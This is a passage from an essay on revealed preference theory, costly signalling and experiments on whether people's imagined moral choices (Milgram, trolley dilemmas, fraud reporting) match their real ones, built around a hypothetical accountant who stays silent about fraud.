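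In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter looked for people who would choose an option they valued less. They recruited 120 people online, of whom 115 completed the survey. Two groups were asked to imagine having promised to help either an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture the next morning. The morning is warm and sunny, and friends invite them to a lake. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, "all things considered", and then said what they would do. In each group, around 31% of those who would keep the promise had rated the lake higher than helping. A third group chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, with no promise involved, and its pattern of answers differed significantly from those of the other two.

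Participants may have rated only how much they would enjoy each day and left the promise out. Messerli and Reuter therefore ran the study again with 98 new participants, who first read that valuing an option means weighing all its positive and negative aspects. Among those who would keep the promise, 36.6% in the acquaintance group and 26.3% in the colleague group still rated the lake higher. Messerli and Reuter conclude that commitments may sometimes guide choices directly, as Sen held.

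The second study does not remove the objection. Its instructions explained valuing with the example of a trip to Europe, where the traveller weighs new food and relaxation against jet lag, homesickness and a missed meeting. These considerations all concern the traveller's own good, so a participant could have followed the instructions faithfully without counting what she owed her colleague. Hausman could then say that her overall ranking put helping first and that the scale did not capture it. Also, no participant in either study actually gave up a day at a lake.

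### What defenders of the theory want from it

Many economists have kept the theory despite these objections. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economists should judge theories by what they predict about choices. In a passage quoted in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they write that economic data consist of choices, and that no physiological examination could measure how averse someone is to risk. By their standard, a new theory based on other evidence adds something only if it predicts new behaviour, which choices can then test.

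They also deny that brain research could refute economic theory. They think this would be as absurd as arguing that some region of the brain does not exist because addicts buy drugs in a consistent pattern. Econlib (2006) replies that they conflate neuroscience with psychology, which, like economics, deals with such things as how likely people think an event is and what they would pay for something. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be revealed by any choice procedure.

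Christopher Clarke (2016) offers a more modest defence in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*. He agrees that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice. But when an economist writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak, he thinks we can treat this as shorthand for a claim about what Eve would choose from various menus. This limits what the economist is claiming, but not what can count as evidence for it. Clarke imagines researchers who spend a year finding out how 20 people choose between Coke and Pepsi, and then notice that the skin's response to a sip of Coke predicts the results. They could test their model on a thousand more people by measuring this response, even though the model is only about choices.

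Clarke's other example is Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for, though he would much rather spend the money on films. An economist who models Adam as fond of kitchenware may predict his monthly spending very well. Clarke would accept that model as a description of Adam's choices but reject it as a description of his psychology. Similarly, the accountant's employer can treat her as someone who prefers silence if it only wants to forecast how many staff will report fraud. Clarke's defence does not support using that model to judge whether she values honesty, because that is a question about her psychology. He also says that he is not answering Hausman's argument from belief or Sen's worry about people who act for others.

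Behaviourism also seems to make explanations empty. If preferring silence just is choosing silence, then "she kept quiet because she preferred to" means that she kept quiet because she kept quiet. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without naming a hidden cause. This reply is reasonable if the observer has watched the accountant make many choices, but it is weaker if the observer has seen only one, because a single choice hardly forms a pattern.

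### Thoma's revision

In reply to the argument from belief, Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) grants that economists must take account of what people believe, but only when describing the options. Tony thought Vesuvio was closed, so the economist should model him as choosing among the places he believed to be open. Vesuvio was not among them, so his choice of dinner reveals nothing about how he ranks it against Bella Napoli. To say that he prefers Vesuvio still means only that he does or would choose it from some suitable set of options.

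Thoma's revision blocks the mistaken inference about Tony. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent now make different choices when they walk through the same door, and nobody can see from their behaviour what either chose. An economist must first find out what they believe, which requires assumptions about what they want. Hausman also asks whether Thoma means actual or hypothetical choices. Someone who has never had to choose between toast and bran flakes may well prefer the toast, so actual choices don't cover all of a person's preferences. A hypothetical choice is a prediction about what the person would do if she believed she had the option, and Hausman thinks that a disposition to choose based on a belief is already a mental state. He concedes to Guala that his view covers only human beings, and that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in a wider sense.

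Another of Thoma's arguments concerns how finely people distinguish their options. She imagines a woman who drinks coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist has to treat tea before a meeting and tea on a quiet day as different options, and make the same kind of distinction for every other circumstance that could matter. Thoma doubts that people carry such detailed preferences in their heads, and concludes that the preferences in economic models are not mental states. Hausman answers that actual choices are no more detailed than the preferences in people's heads. An economist who had watched the woman for weeks might still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because her throat was sore.

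Another difficulty is deciding which beliefs belong in the description of an option. The accountant believes that the reporting form is blue and that the director will see her name on it. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing in it would change what the person chooses, so the description includes the name but not the colour. But the natural explanation is that she cares about being identified and doesn't care about colours. An economist who applies the rule therefore relies on information about her motives. Critics of the theory's revival conclude that Thoma still uses preferences in the ordinary sense, under another name.

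Guala gives an example of what an observer misses by looking only at choices. Two neighbours refuse to contribute to a Christmas fair. One expects that nobody else will contribute, and is sorry that the fair won't take place. The other hates Christmas fairs. The first man's regret is a reason to expect that he would contribute if his neighbours did, before anyone has seen him do so. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this because the regret helps predict choices, but that would make it useful evidence about a preference even though it did not come from a choice.

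### What the accountant may have believed

The accountant's silence might be as weak a guide to how much she values honesty as Tony's dinner is to how much he likes pizza. She may suspect the sales are false but think an innocent explanation is possible. She may believe that the regulator ignores tips from junior staff, that the auditors already know, or that the company's hotline goes to the director's office.

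Differences in belief can hide even a large difference in values. Suppose two accountants would report a fraud only to stop it, and each will accept a loss equal to what stopping it is worth to her multiplied by the chance she thinks her report has of succeeding. The first would give up 20 months' salary to stop the fraud for certain, but she thinks the regulator acts on only one tip in ten, so she will accept a loss of 20 × 0.1 = 2 months' salary. The second would give up only 2 months' salary to stop it, but she is sure the regulator will act, so she will accept the same loss. Both will report if it costs them one month's salary, and neither will if it costs six. As long as their beliefs stay the same, they will make the same choice whatever reporting costs, even though stopping the fraud matters ten times as much to the first.

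To tell them apart, the observer has to change what they believe. Suppose both see convincing records showing that the regulator acts on nine tips in ten. The first will now accept a loss of up to 18 months' salary and the second up to 1.8, so if reporting costs six months' salary, only the first will report. A machine that infers people's goals from their behaviour also needs information about their beliefs. The calculation also leaves out what Sen calls commitment. An accountant who thinks she must not be party to a lie might report the director even if she were certain that nothing would come of it.

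The observer could ask the accountant what she believed, but Hausman notes that inferring a belief from someone saying "I believe it" requires assuming that she is trying to tell the truth. The accountant now has a motive to say that the evidence looked thin, since that sounds better than admitting she was afraid. What she did in private is harder to explain away. People rarely copy invoices to a memory stick if they think the sales were real, so she probably believed that there was a fraud. The two emails she drafted to the auditors are less help, because she may have deleted them after losing her nerve or after deciding that the auditors would do nothing.

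## Why a costly test is argued to be necessary

The accountant has a motive to explain her silence in a flattering way, so many people would conclude that only a sacrifice, not her words, could establish what she values.

1. Talk is cheap, so a person can say that she values honesty whether or not she does.
2. When acting on the value costs little, people who hold it and people who only want to seem to hold it act alike.
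3. When acting on it costs a lot, only the people who hold it act.
4. So only a costly choice tells the two groups apart.

The modern argument draws on economics and anthropology, though Glaucon and Job's Adversary had similar reasons for distrusting virtue that is easy to practice. It compares holders, who have the value, with pretenders, who lack it but want others to think they have it.

### Signals and displays

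Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can identify productive workers when every applicant would claim to be one. He argued that the employer can rely on a signal that applicants choose to acquire at a cost, such as education, provided that the cost is lower for productive workers. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y, counting effort as well as money, and the second group only y/2. Education is assumed not to make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

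A less productive worker who reaches y\* ends up with 2 − y\*, so she does better to skip education and accept 1 if y\* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which beats 1 as long as y\* is less than 2. The two groups therefore separate whenever

1 < y\* < 2.

Within that range, raising the requirement doesn't sort the workers any better and only increases costs for the productive ones. There may also be no requirement that works. Spence notes that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the groups, and three would be too expensive even for the productive workers. A requirement can also persist without conveying any information. If employers assume that anyone without a certificate is unproductive, and the certificate is cheap enough, everyone gets one. An ethics declaration that every accountant signs once a year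 is probably a signal of this kind.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich arrived at a similar idea in 2009 by asking how people should decide whom to learn from. Anyone who adopts whatever beliefs others profess is easy to manipulate, so Henrich proposed that learners look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be costly for someone who did not believe what he was saying. A man who says a wild mushroom is safe can show his belief by eating one. Henrich used the idea to help explain how animal sacrifice and martyrdom spread religious belief.

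If the man is sincere, he expects no harm from eating the mushroom, so a display need not involve any sacrifice. Reporting the director is different, because the accountant would lose her job whether or not she valued honesty. Her report is evidence about her values only if someone who values honesty gains something from reporting that a pretender does not.

### How cheap talk is

Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. It can still affect what the listener does, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it is sometimes believable. They imagine a worker, Sally, whose employer can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If the wrong job would make Sally miserable, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim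 high ability either way and the employer will learn nothing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general rule that cheap talk carries no information when the sender always wants the same response.

So it matters why the accountant was speaking. If the company was looking for people to join a fraud team with long hours and no extra pay, someone who didn't care about fraud would have had little reason to volunteer. If everyone in the room was hoping for promotion, saying "I would report it" was much weaker evidence that she cared.

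This reasoning assumes that people lie whenever they would gain from it, but many don't. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experimental studies in which people could profit by misreporting something that only they knew, and found that they "lie surprisingly little". On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

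Promises seem to bind people too. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, offered online workers either 5 cents with no conditions or 15 cents if they promised to give 5 back later. The researchers later told those who had promised that they would face no penalty for keeping the money. About 95% of them returned it, compared with 33% of a group that could return money but had made no promise. Other people, paid for accurate guesses, estimated on average that only 58% had kept a written promise. In the field study *Promises on the go*, 63% of German students in a cafeteria kept a promise to return at least half of €4, while 22% of a group that had promised nothing returned money.

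The first premise is therefore too strong, but these sums are tiny. When Woike and Kanngiesser multiplied the stakes by ten, so that keeping the promise cost a dollar, the share of people who kept it fell from 98% to 89% among those who had understood the task. That drop is small, and it is almost no evidence of what people would do if keeping a promise meant losing their careers.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a free message helps. Feltovich found that players in a trust game cooperated substantially more when they could see what a partner had done before, but a free message from the partner had little effect. In *Words speak louder than money*, Servátka, Tucker and Vadovic (2011) found that a free message built more trust than a costly gift, and that adding a gift to the message could backfire. People can also trust the wrong signals. In *Real-effort and Communication*,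 Bradley (2024) found that recipients trusted promises more often when the promises had taken more effort to make, although the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy.

Even a sincere speaker may be wrong about herself, and a costly test might reveal that when an honest conversation would not.

### How much a test must cost

A simple model shows when the second and third premises are true. Suppose that a holder puts a worth of v on doing what the value asks, and that a pretender puts none on it. Each gains b if others judge that she holds the value, and acting costs each of them c. So b measures the verdict stakes, and c is the cost of acting. The holder acts if v + b is at least c, and the pretender acts if b is at least c. The test separates them only when

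b < c ≤ v + b.

Here are some results when v is 100.

| Gain from passing (b) | Cost of acting (c) | Holder's net gain (v + b − c) | Pretender's net gain (b − c) | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 110 | 10 | Both |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | −20 | Only the holder |
| 30 | 150 | −20 | −120 | Neither |
| 200 | 50 | 250 | 150 | Both |
| 200 | 250 | 50 | −50 | Only the holder |

The second premise is true only if the reward for passing is at least as large as the cost. Suppose nobody will ever learn who filled in the company's reporting form. Then the reward, b, is 0, and a pretender won't spend ten minutes on the form, though a holder will. A test has to be costly relative to the reward for passing, so a trivial cost is enough when there is no reward.

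The third premise leaves out that holders will also refuse a test that costs too much. With b at 30, neither pretenders nor holders will pay 150. An observer who kept raising the cost to be safe would eventually conclude that nobody values honesty.

In Spence's example, one group gives up more than the other to get the same education. In this model, both groups give up the same amount, but the holder gets 100 back because she cares about acting on the value. So a sacrifice unconnected to the value won't separate the two groups. If the accountant had to run a marathon to prove her honesty, holders and pretenders would have equal reason to run it. This may be why the extra effort in Bradley's experiment did not identify the trustworthy people.

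### When more hangs on the verdict

Suppose the accountant now learns that a hiring panel will hear what she does, which raises b from 30 to 200. A cost of 50 used to deter pretenders, but now only a cost above 200 and up to 300 will separate the two groups. The test at 50 fails because the stakes of the verdict have risen, even though nobody's values have changed.

The observer could restore the test by raising the cost, but she would need to know how much people stand to gain by passing (b), which varies. If b is 30 for some people and 200 for others, only a cost above 200 will deter every pretender, but holders whose b is 30 give up at anything above 130. No single cost can separate all holders from all pretenders once the gap between the largest and smallest b is at least v.

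Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study a similar problem in which people choose how far to go, instead of simply whether to act. They use "natural action" for what a person would do if she had no interest in how others judged her, and "gaming ability" for how cheaply she can go beyond it. In the leading example given by Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, a person with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses an action x. She gains the stakes, s, multiplied by the observer's estimate of η, and pays (x − η)²/γ for the exaggeration. If the observer's estimate goes up by one for each extra unit of x, her best choice is

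x = η + sγ/2.

Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions, which are what they would do if nobody noticed. For example, an accountant with a gaming ability of 1 might naturally spend 10 hours a month checking invoices, while a colleague with a gaming ability of 5 would naturally spend only 4. When the stakes (s) are 2, they spend 11 and 9 hours, so an observer ranks them correctly. When s is 4, they spend 12 and 14 hours, and the colleague looks more conscientious. An observer who expects this will give less credit for long hours, but still can't tell how many of them come from concern about fraud.

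Bénabou and Tirole reach a related conclusion about good deeds in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. In their model, people act from a mixture of altruism, desire for material reward and concern for reputation, but observers see only the deed. If a charity pays its helpers, observers suspect them of doing it for the money, and if it publicises their names, observers suspect them of wanting to look good. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's research on Switzerland, where postal voting made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and it fell in small communities, presumably because some people there had been voting partly to be seen by their neighbours.

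### Putting a price on a promise

Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) compared free and costly promises in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*. Players met in pairs, and each could promise to cooperate before both chose what to do. In every round, each player was equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators did best by cooperating if their partner did too, whereas defectors always earned more by defecting. Defectors still had a reason to promise, because a partner who believed them might cooperate. A promise was free in some sessions and cost 3 points in others. The first two rows below give the results, and the other two are calculated from them.

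| | Free promise | Promise costing 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators who promised** | 82% | 49% |
| **Defectors who promised** | 43% | 4% |
| **Chance that a player who promised was a cooperator** | 66% | 92% |
| **Chance that a player who did not promise was a cooperator** | 24% | 35% |

The fee made a promise much stronger evidence that a player was a cooperator. It also deterred many cooperators from promising, which made silence weaker evidence that a player was a defector. An observer who assumed that everyone who promised was a cooperator and everyone else was a defector would have misjudged 30.5% of players when promises were free and only slightly fewer, 27.5%, when they cost 3 points. Cooperators earned more when promises were free, about 31 points a round compared with 27, because pairs of cooperators cooperated more often.

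Standard theory predicts that defectors will promise as readily as cooperators when promising costs nothing. In the experiment, fewer than half of the defectors promised, and Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that the others were unwilling to make a promise they would break. But the temptation was slight, since luring a partner into cooperating earned a defector only 4 extra points, worth 16 cents. The payoffs players drew in each round also determined their types, so the experiment tests how signals work and shows little about anyone's lasting values.

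### What passing and failing show

In the simple model, a well-chosen cost separates holders from pretenders perfectly. In practice, some holders will not act, which is a false failure, and some pretenders will, which is a false pass. Suppose that 70% of holders and 20% of pretenders pass a test. The chance that someone with a given result is a holder still depends on how common holders were to begin with. This table follows 1,000 people through the test.

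| | Half are holders | Nine in ten are holders |
|---|---|---|
| **Holders who pass** | 350 | 630 |
| **Holders who fail** | 150 | 270 |
| **Pretenders who pass** | 100 | 20 |
| **Pretenders who fail** | 400 | 80 |
| **Chance that someone who passed is a holder** | 350 / 450 = 78% | 630 / 650 = 97% |
| **Chance that someone who failed is a holder** | 150 / 550 = 27% | 270 / 350 = 77% |

Failing the test always counts against a person. But if nine in ten people genuinely hold the value, an observer who treats every failure as proof of pretence will be wrong about three-quarters of the people she condemns. Two observers who see the same accountant stay silent can also reasonably reach different verdicts if one of them began by expecting more accountants to hold the value.

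More tests would help, as long as the failures have separate causes. Someone who starts with a 90% chance of being a holder has a 56% chance after two independent failures and a 32% chance after three. But if the accountant keeps quiet about three frauds, each time because her son needs the company's insurance, the observer learns little more from all three silences than from the first.

### What hypocrisy is evidence of

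Failures like these don't show that honesty itself is worthless, though some people conclude this when those who praise it abandon it as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage. The economist Bryan Caplan's essay *You Don't Believe You!* helps to show the mistake, because it distinguishes two kinds of hypocrisy. In normative hypocrisy, a person's behaviour conflicts with her moral views, as when someone says that everyone has a duty to be vegan but eats meat. The obvious explanation is that she has a moral failing, which hardly bears on whether eating meat is wrong.

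In positive hypocrisy, a person's behaviour conflicts with her description of the facts. For example, someone may say that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier, but still eat meat. Her diet is hard to explain unless she doesn't believe what she said, and Caplan thinks that if she doesn't believe it, other people have little reason to.

If the accountant said that accountants ought to report fraud, her silence leaves that claim about as plausible as it was before. If she said that she herself would report fraud, she was describing her own character, and her silence is strong evidence against the description. Even when a claim is factual, a speaker's conduct is only evidence of what she believes, and how much her belief supports the claim depends on how well placed she is to know. A martyr's death is good evidence that he believed his doctrine but much weaker evidence that the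 doctrine is true, since people have died for doctrines that contradict one another.

Caplan is too quick to infer disbelief from some of his examples. One is a severe alcoholic who says he would never do anything to hurt his family. He may not believe it, or he may believe it each time and misjudge himself, or he may mean it and then give in.

Caplan also thinks that one lapse usually reveals little, since most people have modest integrity and many chances to fall short of their principles. He makes an exception for the very scrupulous. If someone has long kept to demanding principles and breaks just one, observers should start to doubt that she sincerely believes in it, because she would rarely break a principle she held. Suppose the accountant declares every gift from a client and corrects mistakes in her own favour, so that if she valued reporting fraud, she would fail to report it only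 5% of the time, instead of 30%. If the observer was initially 90% sure that she valued it, and pretenders still fail 80% of the time, her silence lowers that figure to 36%, compared with 77% for an ordinary accountant. Caplan grants another explanation, that people had overrated her integrity all along.

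## What people do when an imagined moral choice becomes real

When the accountant said at the training day that she would report fraud, she was only imagining the situation. Psychologists have tested how well such statements predict behavior by comparing what people do in a real moral situation with what people who only imagine it say they would do. Most of these experiments use different people for each part, so they can show that people in general misjudge what they would do, but not which individuals do. A few have asked the same people to imagine a choice and later to make one.

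### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer in a nearby room was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, the participant pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so they could go home with up to £200. Participants met the other volunteer beforehand, felt a weak sample shock, and watched a video of the volunteer's hand reacting to each shock. The other volunteer was actually working for the researchers, who had recorded the videos in advance.

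Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep, on average, £1.53 of the £20. The people who believed the choice was real kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

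However, the two groups answered different questions. The readers said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while the others moved a slider 20 times. A reader who would have spent half had no obvious way to say so. Only 7% of the readers, or two people, would have kept any money, and the average of £1.53 is about what would result if those two had kept everything and the other 24 nothing. The researchers had also recruited the first group for a study of economic decisions, which may have encouraged them to think about money. They excluded four people who doubted that the shocks were real. Some of the remaining 20 may have had doubts they did not mention, though FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that anyone who had kept the money for that reason would have been glad to say so.

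Their second experiment suggests that the thin description accounted for much of the gap. Three more groups imagined the choice in increasing detail. The first, of 63 people, read a longer description. The second, of 18, worked through all 20 decisions on a computer, and the third, of 15, did the same after meeting the other volunteer and feeling the sample shock. People kept significantly more money at each step. The last group kept about as much as the people with real money, although their money was imaginary and they knew that nobody would be shocked.

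People may be able to predict their own behavior quite well once they imagine a situation fully, but 15 people is a small group, and some may have kept the imaginary money because they knew nobody would get hurt. At the training day, the accountant had only the word "fraud" to go on. If the trainer had asked her to picture a director she liked, her next mortgage payment and the email she would have to write, she might have given a less brave and more accurate answer.

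The 20 participants still gave up £7.48 each on average, which the button could have turned into as much as £74.80, so the experiment does not show that people stop caring about strangers once real money is involved. In a 2014 experiment by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues, people chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. Crockett's experiment had no imagined version, so it did not test whether people live up to their predictions, and people who care more about a stranger's pain than their own could still do less about it than they expected.

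### Refusing an order

In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man a stronger shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In one version, according to the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 went to the highest level, two steps past a button that warned of severe shock. Repeating the experiment exactly would be unethical today because of the stress it caused. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) used a milder procedure in *Doubting the power of prestige* and found levels of obedience close to Milgram's. Neither the location nor the way they presented the study made a significant difference.

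People expect that they would soon refuse orders to harm someone. Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure* describes a 2025 study led by the psychologist Philip Mazzocco, in which 414 adults read a vivid first-person account of Milgram's experiment. They marked where they would stop on a dial from 1 to 31, with 31 meaning complete obedience. On average, they thought they would stop at about 7 and the average person at about 12. Mazzocco's team had told half of them beforehand that 65% of Milgram's participants obeyed completely. These readers predicted more obedience from the average person, but not significantly more from themselves.

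Nobody knows where these 414 people would actually have stopped, because Mazzocco's team compared them with people from sixty years earlier and did not put them through the experiment themselves. Still, the readers who knew Milgram's result had good evidence about how people behave in that situation, and they used it only to predict other people's behaviour.

An experiment published in 2012 comes closer to the accountant's position, because its participants could report a wrongdoer. At VU University Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter told each of 149 students about a study he had run on sensory deprivation. The volunteers had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two of them asked to stop. Now he wanted to repeat it with students, and he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part. The message had to use at least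 two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the ill effects. He also hinted at paid work in future. He then left each participant alone for seven minutes in the next room, which had a mailbox and forms for objecting anonymously to the university's research committee.

The researchers described this situation in detail to 138 other students and asked them what they would do and what the average student at the university would do.

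| | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted for themselves | What those 138 predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the message and reported nothing** | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| **Refused to write it** | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| **Reported the experimenter** | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

The students could report the experimenter anonymously by filling in a form, but nine in ten did not. Some of them may still have cared what happened to their friends, so even a test that requires little sacrifice may miss people who hold a value. The experimenter had told them that the committee was already deciding whether to approve the study, so some may have thought it would stop him without their help. They had also come to the laboratory to assist with research, whereas someone who reads a description of the study and has to say what she would do is more likely to look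 for an ethical problem.

Of the 14 students who reported the experimenter, nine had first written the message he wanted, so anyone who saw only the message would have misjudged them. Personality questionnaires, including a scale that measured honesty and humility, did not help to identify the students who resisted. But with only 14 students who reported him and 21 who refused without reporting him, the researchers could have detected only large differences in personality.

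### Shocking one mouse to spare five

In these experiments, people behaved worse than they or others had predicted, and they had something to gain by it, even if only the approval of the man in charge. Researchers have used versions of the trolley dilemma to test whether imagined and real choices also differ when nobody has anything to gain. In the original dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would divert it, but someone who thinks it is wrong to harm an innocent person even to save others would not.

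Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, took students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. Of the 192 students, 84% pressed the button. No mouse received a shock. When 83 other students imagined the same situation, 66% said they would press it.

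Bostyn and colleagues had also asked both groups to rate ten imaginary dilemmas. The 192 students did this a week or two before they came to the laboratory. Among the students who imagined the mice, those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button. Among those who faced the mice, neither the ratings nor measures of empathy or psychopathic traits significantly predicted who pressed it. However, students in this group who approved more of such sacrifices had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable making it.

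It is unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues point out that only 12 had been completely certain of this, that most had felt very uncomfortable, and that leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. But some students who thought a shock was about as likely as not might have chosen differently if they had been sure it would come.

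The article drew four published commentaries in 2019. In one, two psychologists at Tilburg University pointed out a common statistical mistake. The ratings were significantly linked to imagined choices and not to real ones, but this doesn't show that the two links differ. The odds ratio was 2.14 for the imagined choice and 1.35 for the real one, where 1 would mean no link. When the psychologists tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that they had not designed the study for this test and that it had far too few participants to settle it. They still thought the data slightly favoured a weaker link with real choices.

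Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned how the original article had used the ratings. Students had rated both acting and not acting in each dilemma, so the natural measure was how much more they approved of one than the other. This difference came close to significantly predicting what students did to the real mice (p = 0.077). Plunkett and Greene concluded that the data were not evidence against a link, though they were not strong evidence for one either. Bostyn and Roets answered that subtracting one rating from the other loses information, because a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They also argued that a small link would hardly change their conclusion. This last reply is fair if the aim is to predict what a particular student will do, since a link that is barely detectable in 192 people is little help in predicting one person's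 choice. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that what people say about such dilemmas has nothing to do with what they do.

Other objections concerned the purpose of trolley dilemmas. Plunkett and Greene think the dilemmas are valuable mainly because they expose conflicting mental processes that nearly everyone has. On this view, faulting them for not predicting individual behaviour is like faulting a visual illusion for not measuring eyesight. Another commentary argued that imagined dilemmas show how people judge one another, which matters in choosing friends and leaders. Bostyn and Roets agreed that the dilemmas remain useful for these purposes. But an observer who wants to know what the accountant will do needs them to predict behaviour.

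### When the victims are people

Making the choice real had made people more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, but the researchers who wrote the remaining commentary had found the opposite effect when the harm was a child losing a meal. In an experiment by Natalie Gold and colleagues, five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. Among British participants, 91% of those who imagined the choice said they would click, but only 80% of those who made it for real did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

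Bostyn and Roets suggested reasons for the difference. The experiment funded the meals, so the children ended up with more food than they would otherwise have had, whatever participants did. The children were also on another continent and would not miss any meals until weeks later, while the mice were in the room. Any of these factors, or the difference between mice and children, might matter, but the two experiments cannot show which does.

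A later project by Bostyn's group avoided some of these problems by using human victims and real shocks. Participants answered imaginary dilemmas and, two weeks later in the laboratory, met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers were about to receive a painful but safe shock. To spare them, the participant had to walk up to the third, look that person in the eyes and press a button on the person's shoulder. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, whose abstract reports two studies with 794 participants, found that answers to the imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection only "very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. This makes it harder to argue that imagined answers are useless, as the mouse study had seemed to suggest, but an observer who relied on them would still make many mistakes.

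After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched. It may sound reassuring that two-thirds did not. Yet Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision told the researchers nothing about the second. Both things can be true if most people choose the same option. For example, if 79% of people press the button each time, and their two choices are completely unrelated, the share who switch will be

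2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 33%.

When most people make the same choice, an observer who sees someone make it twice learns very little about whether that person acted on a settled principle.

Participants who switched their choice the second time did not necessarily have weak principles. Most wanted to share the pain out fairly, and one told the researchers they had deliberately done the opposite of what they did the first time. An observer who assumed that the only two principles were minimising harm and not causing it would have found this person inconsistent. Other participants thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other for company, or preferred to leave the matter to fate so that they would not be responsible for choosing a victim.

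Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested predictions over a much longer period. He traced 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas online four or five years earlier, and gave them 15 choices about which of the other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their own bonuses were safe. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the imaginary dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise the number of bonuses lost in every case where the numbers differed. This result is notable after so long, but a dollar is a very small loss, and Dickinson's other predictions had less support. In particular, people who had chosen to cause needless deaths in the earlier study were not significantly more likely to destroy more bonuses than they saved.

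Part of the trouble may be that real choices don't predict one another well either. The economists Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Luca Henkel gave people a trolley dilemma with real stakes, along with other tasks in which doing the most good meant using questionable means. People's choices in the trolley dilemma predicted none of their choices in the other tasks. They were much more consistent when they had to weigh their own interests against someone else's. If this holds generally, an observer can better predict how generous someone will be than whether they will break a rule to get a good result.

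### Which gaps hold up

The gap between imagined and real disobedience has the strongest support. People comply with authority far more often than they think they would. The gap was very large in the Amsterdam study, and what Mazzocco's readers said about Milgram's experiment fits the same pattern. People expect others to be more compliant than themselves, but in the Amsterdam study they underestimated others' compliance too.

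People also seem to be more selfish than they imagine when they can gain by harming someone, although the evidence is weaker. The size of the gap in the Cambridge experiment depended heavily on how much detail people had when they imagined the choice. But Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, mentions an earlier study of "moral forecasting" in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted. When the choice is between harming one victim and letting several others suffer, the gap has no settled direction, since the mice and the meals produced opposite results.

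The Amsterdam experiment is the best guide to the accountant's case because she too faced a wrongdoer with authority over her, though the students risked far less by reporting. In that experiment, 64.5% of one group of students predicted that they would report the experimenter, and 9.4% of another group did. If the two groups were alike, at most about 15% (9.4 / 64.5) of the students who predicted that they would report the experimenter would have done so. By that standard, what the accountant said at the training day was a poor guide to what she would do, but her mistake was an ordinary one and doesn't suggest that she was lying.

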